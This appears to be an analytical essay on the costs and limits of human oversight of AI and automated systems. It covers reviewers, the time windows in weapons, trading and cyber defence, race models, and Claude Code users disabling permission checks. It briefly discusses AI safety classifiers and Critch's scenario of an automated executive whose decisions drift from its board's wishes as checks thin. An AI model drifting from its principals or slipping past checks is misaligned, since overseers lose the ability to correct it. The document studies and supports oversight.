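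Reading time also matters, although it is hard to tell how much. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code. But participants who dealt with the defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing, which is consistent with stopping to read and think.

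If a firm doubles the time reviewers spend reading each request, a reviewer who handled ten an hour can handle only five, so the firm has to hire a second reviewer or halve the number of requests. For the payments, an eight-minute review costs $8, and reviewers would have to catch 80% of the wrong payments to justify that cost. Protected reading time is therefore much easier to afford for a few risky requests than for all of them.

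Reviewers may also use the time badly. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades, and asked for a clearer idea of what their job was.

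### AI that helps the reviewer

Better displays can make reviews faster without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. The display saves review time, but the extra confidence could lead a firm to rely on the reviews more than it should. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that AI explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also cites evidence that people defer to AI more when an answer is harder to check, so help with checking should be more useful than a fluent justification.

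AI can do the first check instead. If one action in a thousand is dangerous and a classifier blocks 89% of those, about one in 9,000 of the actions it allows is dangerous. Anthropic's testers stopped 5% of the commands that the classifier allowed. If each dangerous action costs $10,000, having people with that catch rate review everything the classifier allows would be worth about six cents per request. A firm would get more from paying them to read a few high-stakes requests carefully.

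The automatic check costs money to run because the classifier uses extra computing for each action it judges. Anthropic covers this cost for subscribers on several plans. A firm that builds its own checker also has to keep testing it, since people who stop reviewing individual actions will no longer notice when it gets worse.

### Checking the statement instead of the proof

Review can take much less human effort in mathematics and some kinds of software. A proof assistant, such as the program Lean, checks a formal proof one step at a time and rejects it if any step doesn't follow. A person then has to read only the statement being proved, the definitions it uses, and the list of assumptions, however long the AI's proof is.

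Reviewers need to read the statement carefully because a correct proof of the wrong statement is useless. Suppose a firm asks an AI to write a program that sorts a list and to prove that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, so the firm also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. A reviewer has a fair chance of catching this omission, unlike a slip on line 40,000, because the whole requirement fits on half a page.

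Suppose a proof has 10,000 steps and a person needs a minute to check each. Checking them all would take 167 hours, while reading the theorem's statement might take half an hour. If the AI needs ten hours to write a formal proof, which a computer can check, a firm that reads only the statement works at 95% of the speed of one that reads nothing. But a formal proof may take longer to write than an ordinary one. If an ordinary proof would take the AI five hours, a rival that skips the formal version finishes in less than half the time, without knowing whether its result is right.

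Proving that software is correct is possible only where someone can state exactly what counts as correct. A firm could prove that its software never sends a payment above $500 without a recorded approval, but no proof about the software can show that the supplier is genuine or that the approver read the invoice.

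## Decisions that must be made faster than people can act

Some actions are useful only within a time window. Firing at an incoming missile is useless five seconds after it hits the ship, whereas an insurer can approve a claim half an hour late and still settle it.

Let W be the length of the window and R the time until a person responds. If a machine would always act in time, the restrained actor keeps the full benefit in a given case when R is shorter than W, and loses all of it when R is longer. Over many cases,

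retained share of threats stopped = probability that R is less than W

Suppose a security team has to disconnect a hacked computer before the intruder moves on to a second one. The security company CrowdStrike, in its *2026 Global Threat Report*, put the average time that criminal intruders needed for this in 2025 at 29 minutes, and the fastest at 27 seconds. If every response took exactly 30 minutes, the team would stop nobody within a 29-minute window and everybody within a 31-minute one. Real response times vary. If they follow the exponential distribution, as they do in the simple queue with one reviewer, and average m, the retained share is 1 − e^(−W/m):

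| Average human response | Stopped, 29-minute window | Stopped, 27-second window |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 94% | 4% |
| 30 minutes | 62% | 1.5% |
| 1 hour | 38% | 0.7% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 0.1% |

If a firm pays for a faster night shift and cuts its average response time from an hour to ten minutes, it is much better protected against an intruder of average speed but barely better protected against the fastest ones.

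### Missile defence

A missile that skims the sea stays below a ship's horizon until it is close. With heights in metres, a radar can see it at a distance of about

4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height) kilometres

A radar 20 metres up can detect a missile flying at five metres from about 28 kilometres away at most. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives 92 seconds later. At 900 metres per second, it arrives in 31 seconds. Phalanx, the radar-guided gun that the US Navy uses as a last defence against missiles, is effective at roughly 1.5 kilometres. The slower missile covers that distance in five seconds and the faster one in less than two. Phalanx can therefore search, track and fire without a person approving the shot.

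Crews using Aegis, the navy's larger combat system, decide more beforehand. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) describes how they write rules, called doctrine statements, for traits such as a target's speed, height and direction. In the most automatic mode, the ship fires at any target that fits an active rule unless someone intervenes. The captain decides which rules to activate and when, and the crew can block all firing with a switch.

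Leaving the machine off is also risky. When an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in 1987, the ship's Phalanx was on standby, and 37 sailors died.

The best-documented failures in the other direction involve Patriot, the US Army's land-based system, during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew of two. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry (2004), Patriot classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria covered such missiles worldwide and were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The Tornado's electronic identification had probably failed. The battery's crew had poor links to other units and about a minute to decide whether to fire.

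A person therefore approved that shot. The inquiry also concluded that Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change. The crew had to decide within a minute only if the missile was real, but finding out would have taken part of that minute.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. In Scharre's account, operators saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, and a headquarters ordered the launchers to be made ready. The headquarters apparently did not mean this as an order to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired.

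The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in *Patriot System Performance* that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. It also engaged the two friendly aircraft, so two of its eleven engagements were disastrous mistakes. The panel thought the largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but this war had few missiles and many friendly aircraft. It recommended involving operators more.

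A military can sometimes give its operators more time instead. By the same formula, a radar on an aircraft at 10,000 metres could detect the sea-skimming missile from about 420 kilometres away, which would extend the 92 seconds to 23 minutes. Such aircraft are expensive, and a fleet can't keep one everywhere.

### Electronic trading

Traders have much less time to act. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied brief price gaps between a fund in New York and a futures contract in Chicago that track the same American share index. The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. A person needs about 200 milliseconds to react to a light, so a firm that had a trader approve each order would have been too slow to profit from a typical gap in either year.

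In automated trading, a program decides what to buy or sell, when, and at what price. People choose the strategy beforehand and set limits on it. A 2010 US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls that reject certain orders before they reach it. Using thresholds the broker sets, these controls reject orders that include those exceeding a credit or capital limit and those whose price or size looks like a mistake.

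Knight Capital, one of the largest American share traders, showed on 1 August 2012 how quickly a firm without working limits can lose money. According to the SEC's order against the firm (2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. An old function on that server became active again and kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones had been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

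People were present throughout. Before the market opened, the firm's systems had sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but these weren't designed as alerts and staff didn't act on them. When staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The firm ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them. At that morning's average pace, a working limit would have stopped the trading in less than a second.

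### Cyber defence

Defenders of computer networks have limited time to respond after an intruder gets in, and again after a flaw in their software is published. CrowdStrike's average of 29 minutes, down from 48 the year before, measures the first. *State of Exploitation 2026*, by the security company VulnCheck, covers the flaws that the company learned in 2025 were being used by attackers. In about 29% of cases, the attacks had begun on or before the day the flaw was published. A firm that waits for the announcement in those cases has no time to act before the attacks begin, however quickly it approves the patch.

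Security software flags suspicious logins and programs, and can disconnect a computer from the network within seconds. People decide beforehand which computers the software may disconnect, how high its confidence must be, and which patches can be installed without testing.

Defenders faced a hard test of the second window in autumn 2026. PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which researchers had found in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers,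 but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass attacks.

This window apparently lasted days for most sites, long enough for people to make decisions, but nobody knew in advance that the attackers would be so slow. Limiting access also gave administrators more time to test the patch, but it turned away some visitors, which a bank can't do for long.

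Hurrying can also cause harm. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the US director of national intelligence attributed the agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. So only the agency's outage is evidence about hurried patching, and that evidence rests on one official's explanation.

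A clearer case is CrowdStrike's own faulty update of July 2024. The company sends its customers frequent small updates to help their computers recognise new attacks. It withdrew this one after 78 minutes, but by then the update had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of those computers first, only about 85,000 would have crashed, though the other 99% would have waited a little longer for the new protection. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases afterwards.

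### Moving the decision earlier

In all three fields, people keep some control by making decisions in advance. They can set limits, such as Knight's $2 million. They can write rules of engagement, which define what the machine may act against and under what conditions. Or they can give the machine a standing permission that expires unless someone renews it.

If the advance permission covers a fraction c of the urgent cases and people handle the others, then

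retained share = c + (1 − c) × probability that a person responds in time

Suppose 90% of a firm's break-ins start on laptops, which its software is allowed to disconnect immediately, and 10% start on payment servers, which it can disconnect only if a person approves. If that person takes ten minutes on average to respond, the firm stops about 99% of intruders who need 29 minutes and 90% of those who need 27 seconds. If a person had to approve every disconnection, the firm would stop 94% of the slower intruders and 4% of the faster ones.

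The firm has good reason to treat laptops and servers differently. If a successful intrusion costs $50,000 and disconnecting a laptop for an hour costs $50, the software should disconnect the laptop whenever the chance of an intrusion is above 0.1%. Disconnecting a payment server for an hour might cost $20,000, so the software should do that only when the chance is above 40%.

The disconnection can also be set to expire. The software cuts off the laptop for an hour, and a person then decides whether to extend this. This lets the software act quickly while leaving any lasting decision to a person. Stock exchanges do something similar when a steep fall in prices triggers a 15-minute halt. Air defence has no equivalent, because shooting down an aircraft is irreversible.

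Commanders can give weapons permission to fire automatically that expires after a set time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a battery in automatic mode wrongly fires once in 10,000 hours. Sixty batteries left in that mode for 30 days would make about four such mistakes. If commanders allowed it for only two hours a day, when they expected an attack, the expected number would fall to 0.36. But for the other 22 hours the batteries could respond only as fast as people could act, and a sensible enemy would prefer to attack then.

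Expiry also helps only if the person renewing the permission thinks about each renewal. An officer who renews it every four hours makes six decisions a day, far fewer than if they had to approve every target. But after a quiet month, renewing could become as automatic as clicking through Claude Code's prompts. A useful renewal would require the officer to check something that might have changed, such as which friendly flights will cross the area in the next four hours.

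### When nobody foresaw the situation

The main weakness of deciding early is that people have to guess what will happen. Patriot's designers wrote criteria for recognising a missile, and a descending Tornado met them. Better criteria would have helped, and so would a working link to units that knew where the aircraft was. But any rule for identifying the enemy could also match something else.

A limit on the total effect of automated actions needs less foresight. Nobody at Knight imagined that one server would revive an old function, but a $2 million cap applies regardless of why the money is going out. Similarly, a rule can let security software disconnect at most 2% of a firm's computers in an hour without human approval. If the software mistakes a routine update for an attack, staff can keep using the other 98%.

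Such a cap can also stop the right action. If an intruder really has reached 10% of the computers, the 2% limit would leave most of those machines connected while the software waited for an answer. Limits can also interact in ways their designers didn't expect. On the morning of 24 August 2015, rules that pause trading in a single share after a sharp price move caused nearly 1,300 halts across American markets. Many of these halts were in funds that hold other shares, and they made the funds harder to value just when investors wanted to sell them.

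Caps give the least protection where a single action does the harm. A Patriot battery limited to one launch an hour could still have destroyed the Tornado. Control in advance therefore works well for trading, where losses can build up over many trades, as Knight's did over millions of small ones. It also works well for most cyber defence, where someone can reconnect a computer that was wrongly disconnected. It works worst for weapons, because the first mistake may do all the harm.

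The usual proposal is to have people supervise the machine and override it, which works if they know something the rules leave out and have time to use it. *The Dead Hand* (Hoffman, 2009) describes how Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, responded in 1983 when his satellite warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. He reported a false alarm, partly because a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles. A rule that relayed every high-confidence warning would have relayed this one. Petrov had minutes to decide and a reason to doubt the warning. The Patriot crew had one minute and no such reason, and Knight's staff had 45 minutes but misunderstood the fault.

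Some decision windows are also shorter than they need to be. When a missile is approaching, the enemy determines how long defenders have to respond, but an army choosing targets for its own air strikes can often take longer. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI may make targeting too fast for people to authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, checking it for an hour is an ordinary delay, and lack of time is no reason to skip the check.

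### What the United States and China said

President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as adding in the same sentence that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he spoke of not launching any "major military operation" without a human being involved.

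The first of these statements covers any military decision, and the other two only major ones. If a person has to take part in each decision to fire, a ship can't use its Phalanx missile defence in automatic mode. If the agreement concerns only major operations, Phalanx is probably allowed, since shooting down one missile is hardly a major operation. The word "involved" is also vague. It could mean that an officer approves every launch, or that a captain switched on the automatic mode three hours earlier.

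The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, is more precise. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also exempts some defensive systems from the special senior review that autonomous weapons otherwise need. To qualify, a system must be supervised by operators and protect crewed ships or bases from attacks that leave little time to respond. The US and China could have drawn a similar line in writing, but their agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). A week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

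Both leaders did talk about AI more generally. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, adds that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, AI should be kept "always under human control", a phrase that Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, had already reported from the Chinese summary of talks in September. This wording is broader than Bessent's version and even less specific about who has to approve what.

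In written statements in September, the US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical sentences about this from the White House and the Chinese State Council, none of which mention military use. The channel could still be valuable if an automatic system fired by mistake, because one government could tell the other that it had not ordered an attack. It would help only if the other government could wait for the call before responding.

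An earlier agreement was narrower but firmer. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The official Chinese summary included the same point, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's version of the story, so both governments endorsed a commitment about one clearly defined decision. In 2026 an American official described a commitment covering far more decisions, but left open whether it includes those that a machine has to make in seconds.

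Even a precisely worded agreement would be hard to verify. An inspector can count launchers, but a crew can switch a launcher from manual to automatic in moments, and it looks the same from outside in both modes. Bessent said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement. That is more plausible for decisions where a few minutes' delay does little harm than for those where each side fears that the other's weapons will fire first.

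## When a small advantage is enough to make rivals drop oversight

Even if full delegation adds little performance, rivals may still have good reason to drop oversight. An actor gains by dropping it when

value of the extra performance > its own expected loss from accidents + expected penalties + value it places on control

A firm's incentive to drop oversight is the extra profit from doing so, minus the expected losses and the value its managers place on control for its own sake. Suppose a firm could earn an extra $2 million a year by removing sign-offs that slow its agents by 5%. Removing them would raise the yearly risk of a $150 million accident by one percentage point, an expected loss of $1.5 million. A regulator would have a one in ten chance of noticing and would fine the firm $3 million, an expected fine of $0.3 million. The firm would therefore gain $0.2 million a year if its managers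 placed no value on control itself, but they would keep the sign-offs if knowing what their agents are doing were worth $0.5 million a year to them.

### Rivals who expect to meet again

Firms that compete for years can punish each other for dropping human checks, which gives each a reason to keep them. Suppose two firms decide every quarter whether to keep their checks. Each earns 3 if both keep them and 1 if both drop them. If only one drops them, it earns T, which is more than 3, and the other earns nothing. Any single quarter is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm earns more by dropping its checks whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both keep them than if both drop them.

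Now suppose each firm keeps its checks until the other drops them, then drops its own for good. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value of a payoff next quarter relative to the same payoff now. A firm that always keeps its checks gets 3/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that drops them gets T once and 1 in every later quarter, or T + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping them pays at least as well if

δ ≥ (T − 3) / (T − 1)

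If the payoff from defection is 3.1, a discount factor of 0.05 is enough for a firm to keep its checks, so even an extremely impatient firm would keep them. If the payoff is 5, the discount factor has to be at least 0.5. This is the best argument that a small gain from full delegation leads to little defection.

Small penalties can also be enough. When defection pays 3.1, any expected penalty above 0.1 removes the temptation, even if the firms never meet again. A fine of just over 1 with a 10% chance of detection meets that threshold. When defection pays 5, the expected penalty has to exceed 2. A penalty just above 0.1 works only while each firm expects the other to keep its checks. If one drops them, the other will keep its own only if the expected penalty exceeds 1.

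A rival also has to notice that a firm has dropped oversight before it can respond. Outsiders can see what a firm ships, but not whether anyone reviewed it first. If a rival takes four quarters to find out, the defector earns T four times, and the required discount factors rise to 0.47 and 0.84. Similarly, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find in a model of two AI firms that the longer a firm can hide new capabilities, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds.

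The discount factor must also account for the chance that there will be another quarter. If a firm thinks there is a 96% chance that this quarter will settle the race for good, its discount factor is at most 0.04, and even a payoff of 3.1 is enough to make it defect.

### A 5% gap in a contest

The payoff of 3.1 assumes that a small edge brings a small reward. In a contest, the reward can be far larger than the edge. A common formula gives a competitor with performance x a chance of beating one with performance y of

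x^m / (x^m + y^m)

where m measures how much performance matters relative to luck, reputation and everything else.

| Rival's performance, as a share of the leader's | Leader's chance at m = 1 | At m = 10 | At m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 53% | 62% |
| 95% | 51% | 63% | 93% |
| 80% | 56% | 90% | over 99.9% |

Hairdressers probably compete at a low m, since one who is slightly slower than the others still keeps most of their own customers. When traders race for the same price gap, m is very high, because a trader whose order arrives second gets nothing.

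Suppose two equally good firms compete for a contract worth $1 billion, and human sign-off reduces performance by 5%. If only one firm drops sign-off, its expected winnings rise by $13 million at m = 1, $125 million at m = 10 and $429 million at m = 50, although the performance gain is the same in all three cases. If the other firm then drops sign-off too, each again has a 50% chance of winning, and each has taken on the risk of accidents without improving its chance of winning.

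The 5% gap may also grow. In the earlier example, relative speed with the same half-hour sign-off fell from 95% to 17% as the AI got faster. At that gap, the faster firm wins 86% of the time even at m = 1.

### Small differences that compound

If an organisation's output helps it grow, a constant difference in growth rates becomes an increasing difference in size. This could happen at an AI laboratory whose models help to build their successors. If a follower starts at the same size as the leader and grows at 95% of the leader's rate, it will have doubled nine and a half times when the leader has doubled ten times, and will be 2^(−0.5), or 71%, of the leader's size. At 70% of the leader's rate, it will have doubled seven times and will be 12.5% of the leader's size.

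The difference looks smaller when measured in time. If the leader's ten doublings take five years, the follower at 95% reaches the same level about three months after the leader, and the follower at 70% about 26 months after. A software company might lose a few customers because of a three-month delay, but in a military rivalry the leader might use those three months to make its advantage permanent.

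For its advantage to compound, the leader must also keep its gains to itself. If the follower can copy new methods, hire the leader's staff or buy access to its models, the follower shares some of the leader's growth. A 5% difference in internal speed may then leave the follower behind by a fairly stable amount.

### Who bears the loss

The defection condition includes only the losses that fall on the actor. In the opening example, the accident costs $150 million, but a firm worth $50 million can lose at most $50 million before it goes bankrupt. Its expected loss falls from $1.5 million to $0.5 million, so its gain from dropping the sign-offs rises from $0.2 million to $1.2 million. The accident is just as likely and harmful, but customers and creditors bear most of the loss.

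AI laboratories may face a similar problem, but with much larger accidents. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy them all. With three laboratories, each counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, because the other two bear the rest. Together, the three still ignore what everyone else would lose.

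### Close races

Economists and philosophers have built several models of how the value of a lead affects risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

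If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the solution takes only a few lines. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and a win is worth s × e more than a rival's win. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

s = μ / (e × n)

or full safety if the result is above 1. When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners, and teams choose to be safer. Armstrong and colleagues draw the same conclusion as the hopeful argument, that teams are less inclined to skimp on safety if it gives them only a small advantage.

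The formulas for all three levels of information give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More enmity makes the race more dangerous. In these examples, more information does too, because teams take more risks when they know they are weak or closely matched. When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, e. If μ is 20, abandoning all safety gives a team an advantage worth only a twentieth of the range in capability. With two teams and full enmity, the average chance of disaster is then 5%. But even this small advantage can make a close race very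 dangerous. If the leader is only 0.05 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 5%, and the chance of disaster is 95%.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything). In the paper's model, the pressure to race is greatest when the two sides are nearly level. A leader with a comfortable margin may prefer to pause, but a rival that is behind may see the pause as a chance to catch up.

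Experiments also suggest that an actor's position in the race affects how much risk it takes. In the game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two players choose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, and the race then has a 20% chance of ending after each round. Unsafe development always yields more in the current round, but at the end the winner may suffer a setback that depends on how often it chose the unsafe option. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested people in a race of this kind and found that falling behind led to riskier choices. If real organisations behave in the same way, a restrained actor that loses 5% of its speed is most likely to give up its checks when it is already behind.

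### The size of the prize

In Gan's model, much can depend on the commercial prize. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving a year ahead of rivals multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning the prize by about 2.5.

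By the same formula, a laboratory one month ahead of two equal rivals has a 35.0% chance of winning instead of 33.3%. If the prize is worth $100 billion, the extra month raises the laboratory's expected winnings by about $1.7 billion. That would pay for many human reviewers, but it also gives the laboratory a strong reason not to wait for their reviews.

Gan works out how much safer a month's delay has to make the world before a laboratory will accept it:

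required fall in hazard = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of what the laboratories stand to gain. With three laboratories, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the answer is 8.3%, in units where a total of 139% corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the laboratories decided together, they would accept the delay in return for only 0.25%, because one of them would get the prize however fast they moved, and most of the difference comes from competition between them.

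| How much arriving early matters | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Baseline | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Twice the baseline | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from an illustrative scenario and chose the strength of the contest so that laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research. With a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the contest explains on average less than half of the gap between racing and coordination. The model also concerns the overall pace of research, so it can explain why a month matters to a laboratory but can't be used to estimate how many months its human checks take.

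In the baseline case, if one of the three laboratories slows to the pace that all three would choose together, the other two reduce their research from 50% to 35% of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. It would fall to 6% if all three slowed down, so one laboratory slowing alone achieves about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would.

Safety rules may not remove the pressure to go faster. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to internal controls and outside audits. Gan notes that the accord sets no limit on speed. When all laboratories in the model must spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, they also raise capability research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%.

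### When the danger itself restrains rivals

A large enough shared danger can encourage restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a slower, fixed pace. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both risk a disaster that ends their profits.

Suppose that a firm's own development at full speed raises its profits by 10% a year, while its rival's development at full speed lowers them by 6%. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow by 4% a year. If both advance at half speed so that safety work can keep up, profits grow by 2%. Racing therefore makes both firms worse off if it adds more than a 2% annual risk of disaster, although one firm might still gain by speeding up alone.

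Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. A firm may therefore drop human checks that prevent only rare accidents, even for a small gain, if doing so adds too little risk to deter it.

Roussel and colleagues similarly find that both states will pause if they think losing control of superintelligence would be bad enough compared with losing the race. They assume a 15% chance that racing leads to catastrophe. They also find signs that concern about AI is rising, and argue that this makes a pause more plausible. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns, however, that officials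 who understand the danger might still accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they find falling behind a rival unacceptable.

### Whether competition must remove human control

These models leave open how far the process goes. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch argues that competition selects for companies that produce and trade faster, until people control nothing important. Kulveit and colleagues later made a similar prediction for society as a whole. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what the people they serve want), disagreed with Critch in a long exchange.

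Christiano argued that a company can be fully automated and still serve its owners. Its AI can negotiate as fast as any rival's and reinvest as much, then use the proceeds as the shareholders wish. Competition puts pressure on how the company produces things but doesn't determine what the production is for. He asked why an AI working for the shareholders would let the company's resources go to any purpose but theirs.

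Christiano also thought that keeping human goals was too small a disadvantage for competition to matter much. By his estimate, someone who saves 95% of their income when the average is 99% would lose about half their share of the world's wealth while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is about 31%. He added that taxes already move much more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

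Critch replied that companies lose control by consulting people less and less. At first, the automated chief executive regularly checks its decisions with the board. The board finds that this slows the company and tells the chief executive to check less often, even after the chief executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well. Other boards do the same, and each wishes the others would stop.

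Christiano argued that an AI that drifts from its owners' wishes unless they keep checking it is already misaligned. He thought the remedy would be to build a better one, because a board that can trust its AI loses little by consulting it less. Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that small imperfections add up, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Another participant thought a few powerful governments could force companies to slow down, and would do so if their own AI advisers warned them of a disaster. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that competition between rival cultures would make them lose control over AI this century, leading to human extinction.

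Christiano makes a good case that competition doesn't have to remove human control, but his argument gives less support for keeping human sign-offs. Owners could keep the final say over a company's purpose while removing every approval step inside it, which would still be full delegation. His argument also depends on the owners' trust in the AI being justified, and he makes an exception if alignment turns out to be hard. A firm that drops its checks to keep up with rivals, before it has good evidence that its AI is reliable, is in the situation Critch describes.

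But keeping a person in the process doesn't always help. In another of Critch's stories, two countries use AI to detect attacks, and each has promised to retaliate with everything it has. A false alarm kills everyone, both in the version where the machines respond automatically and in the version where officials respond under instructions to retaliate.

### What Claude Code's users did

People also drop checks when the gain is small and no rival is forcing them to. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks turned off, and that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule to allow certain shell commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. The share of users with a standing rule was growing by about one percentage point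 a week, a pace that would bring it to 100% within a year.

Claude Code can ask for dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Answering 200 prompts at five seconds each takes about 17 minutes, or 3.5% of an eight-hour day. Being able to leave the agent alone is probably worth more than those minutes. An employee who does so gets the convenience, and the loss side of the defection condition is also small for them because the employer or its customers bear most of the loss if the agent deletes something important.

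These figures show that many people will give up a safeguard without a large reward. They don't show that competition caused the change. Some users may bypass the checks only in a sandbox, and others may be working on hobby projects.

Pressure to drop a slow check can lead a company to adopt a faster one. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode, which uses a classifier to check actions, because constant approval prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether. The classifier has since refused at least one action in about 10% of sessions there. A company that had insisted on manual approval might have ended up with no checks and also given up whatever part of the 25% gain in pull requests is real.

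### One check at a time

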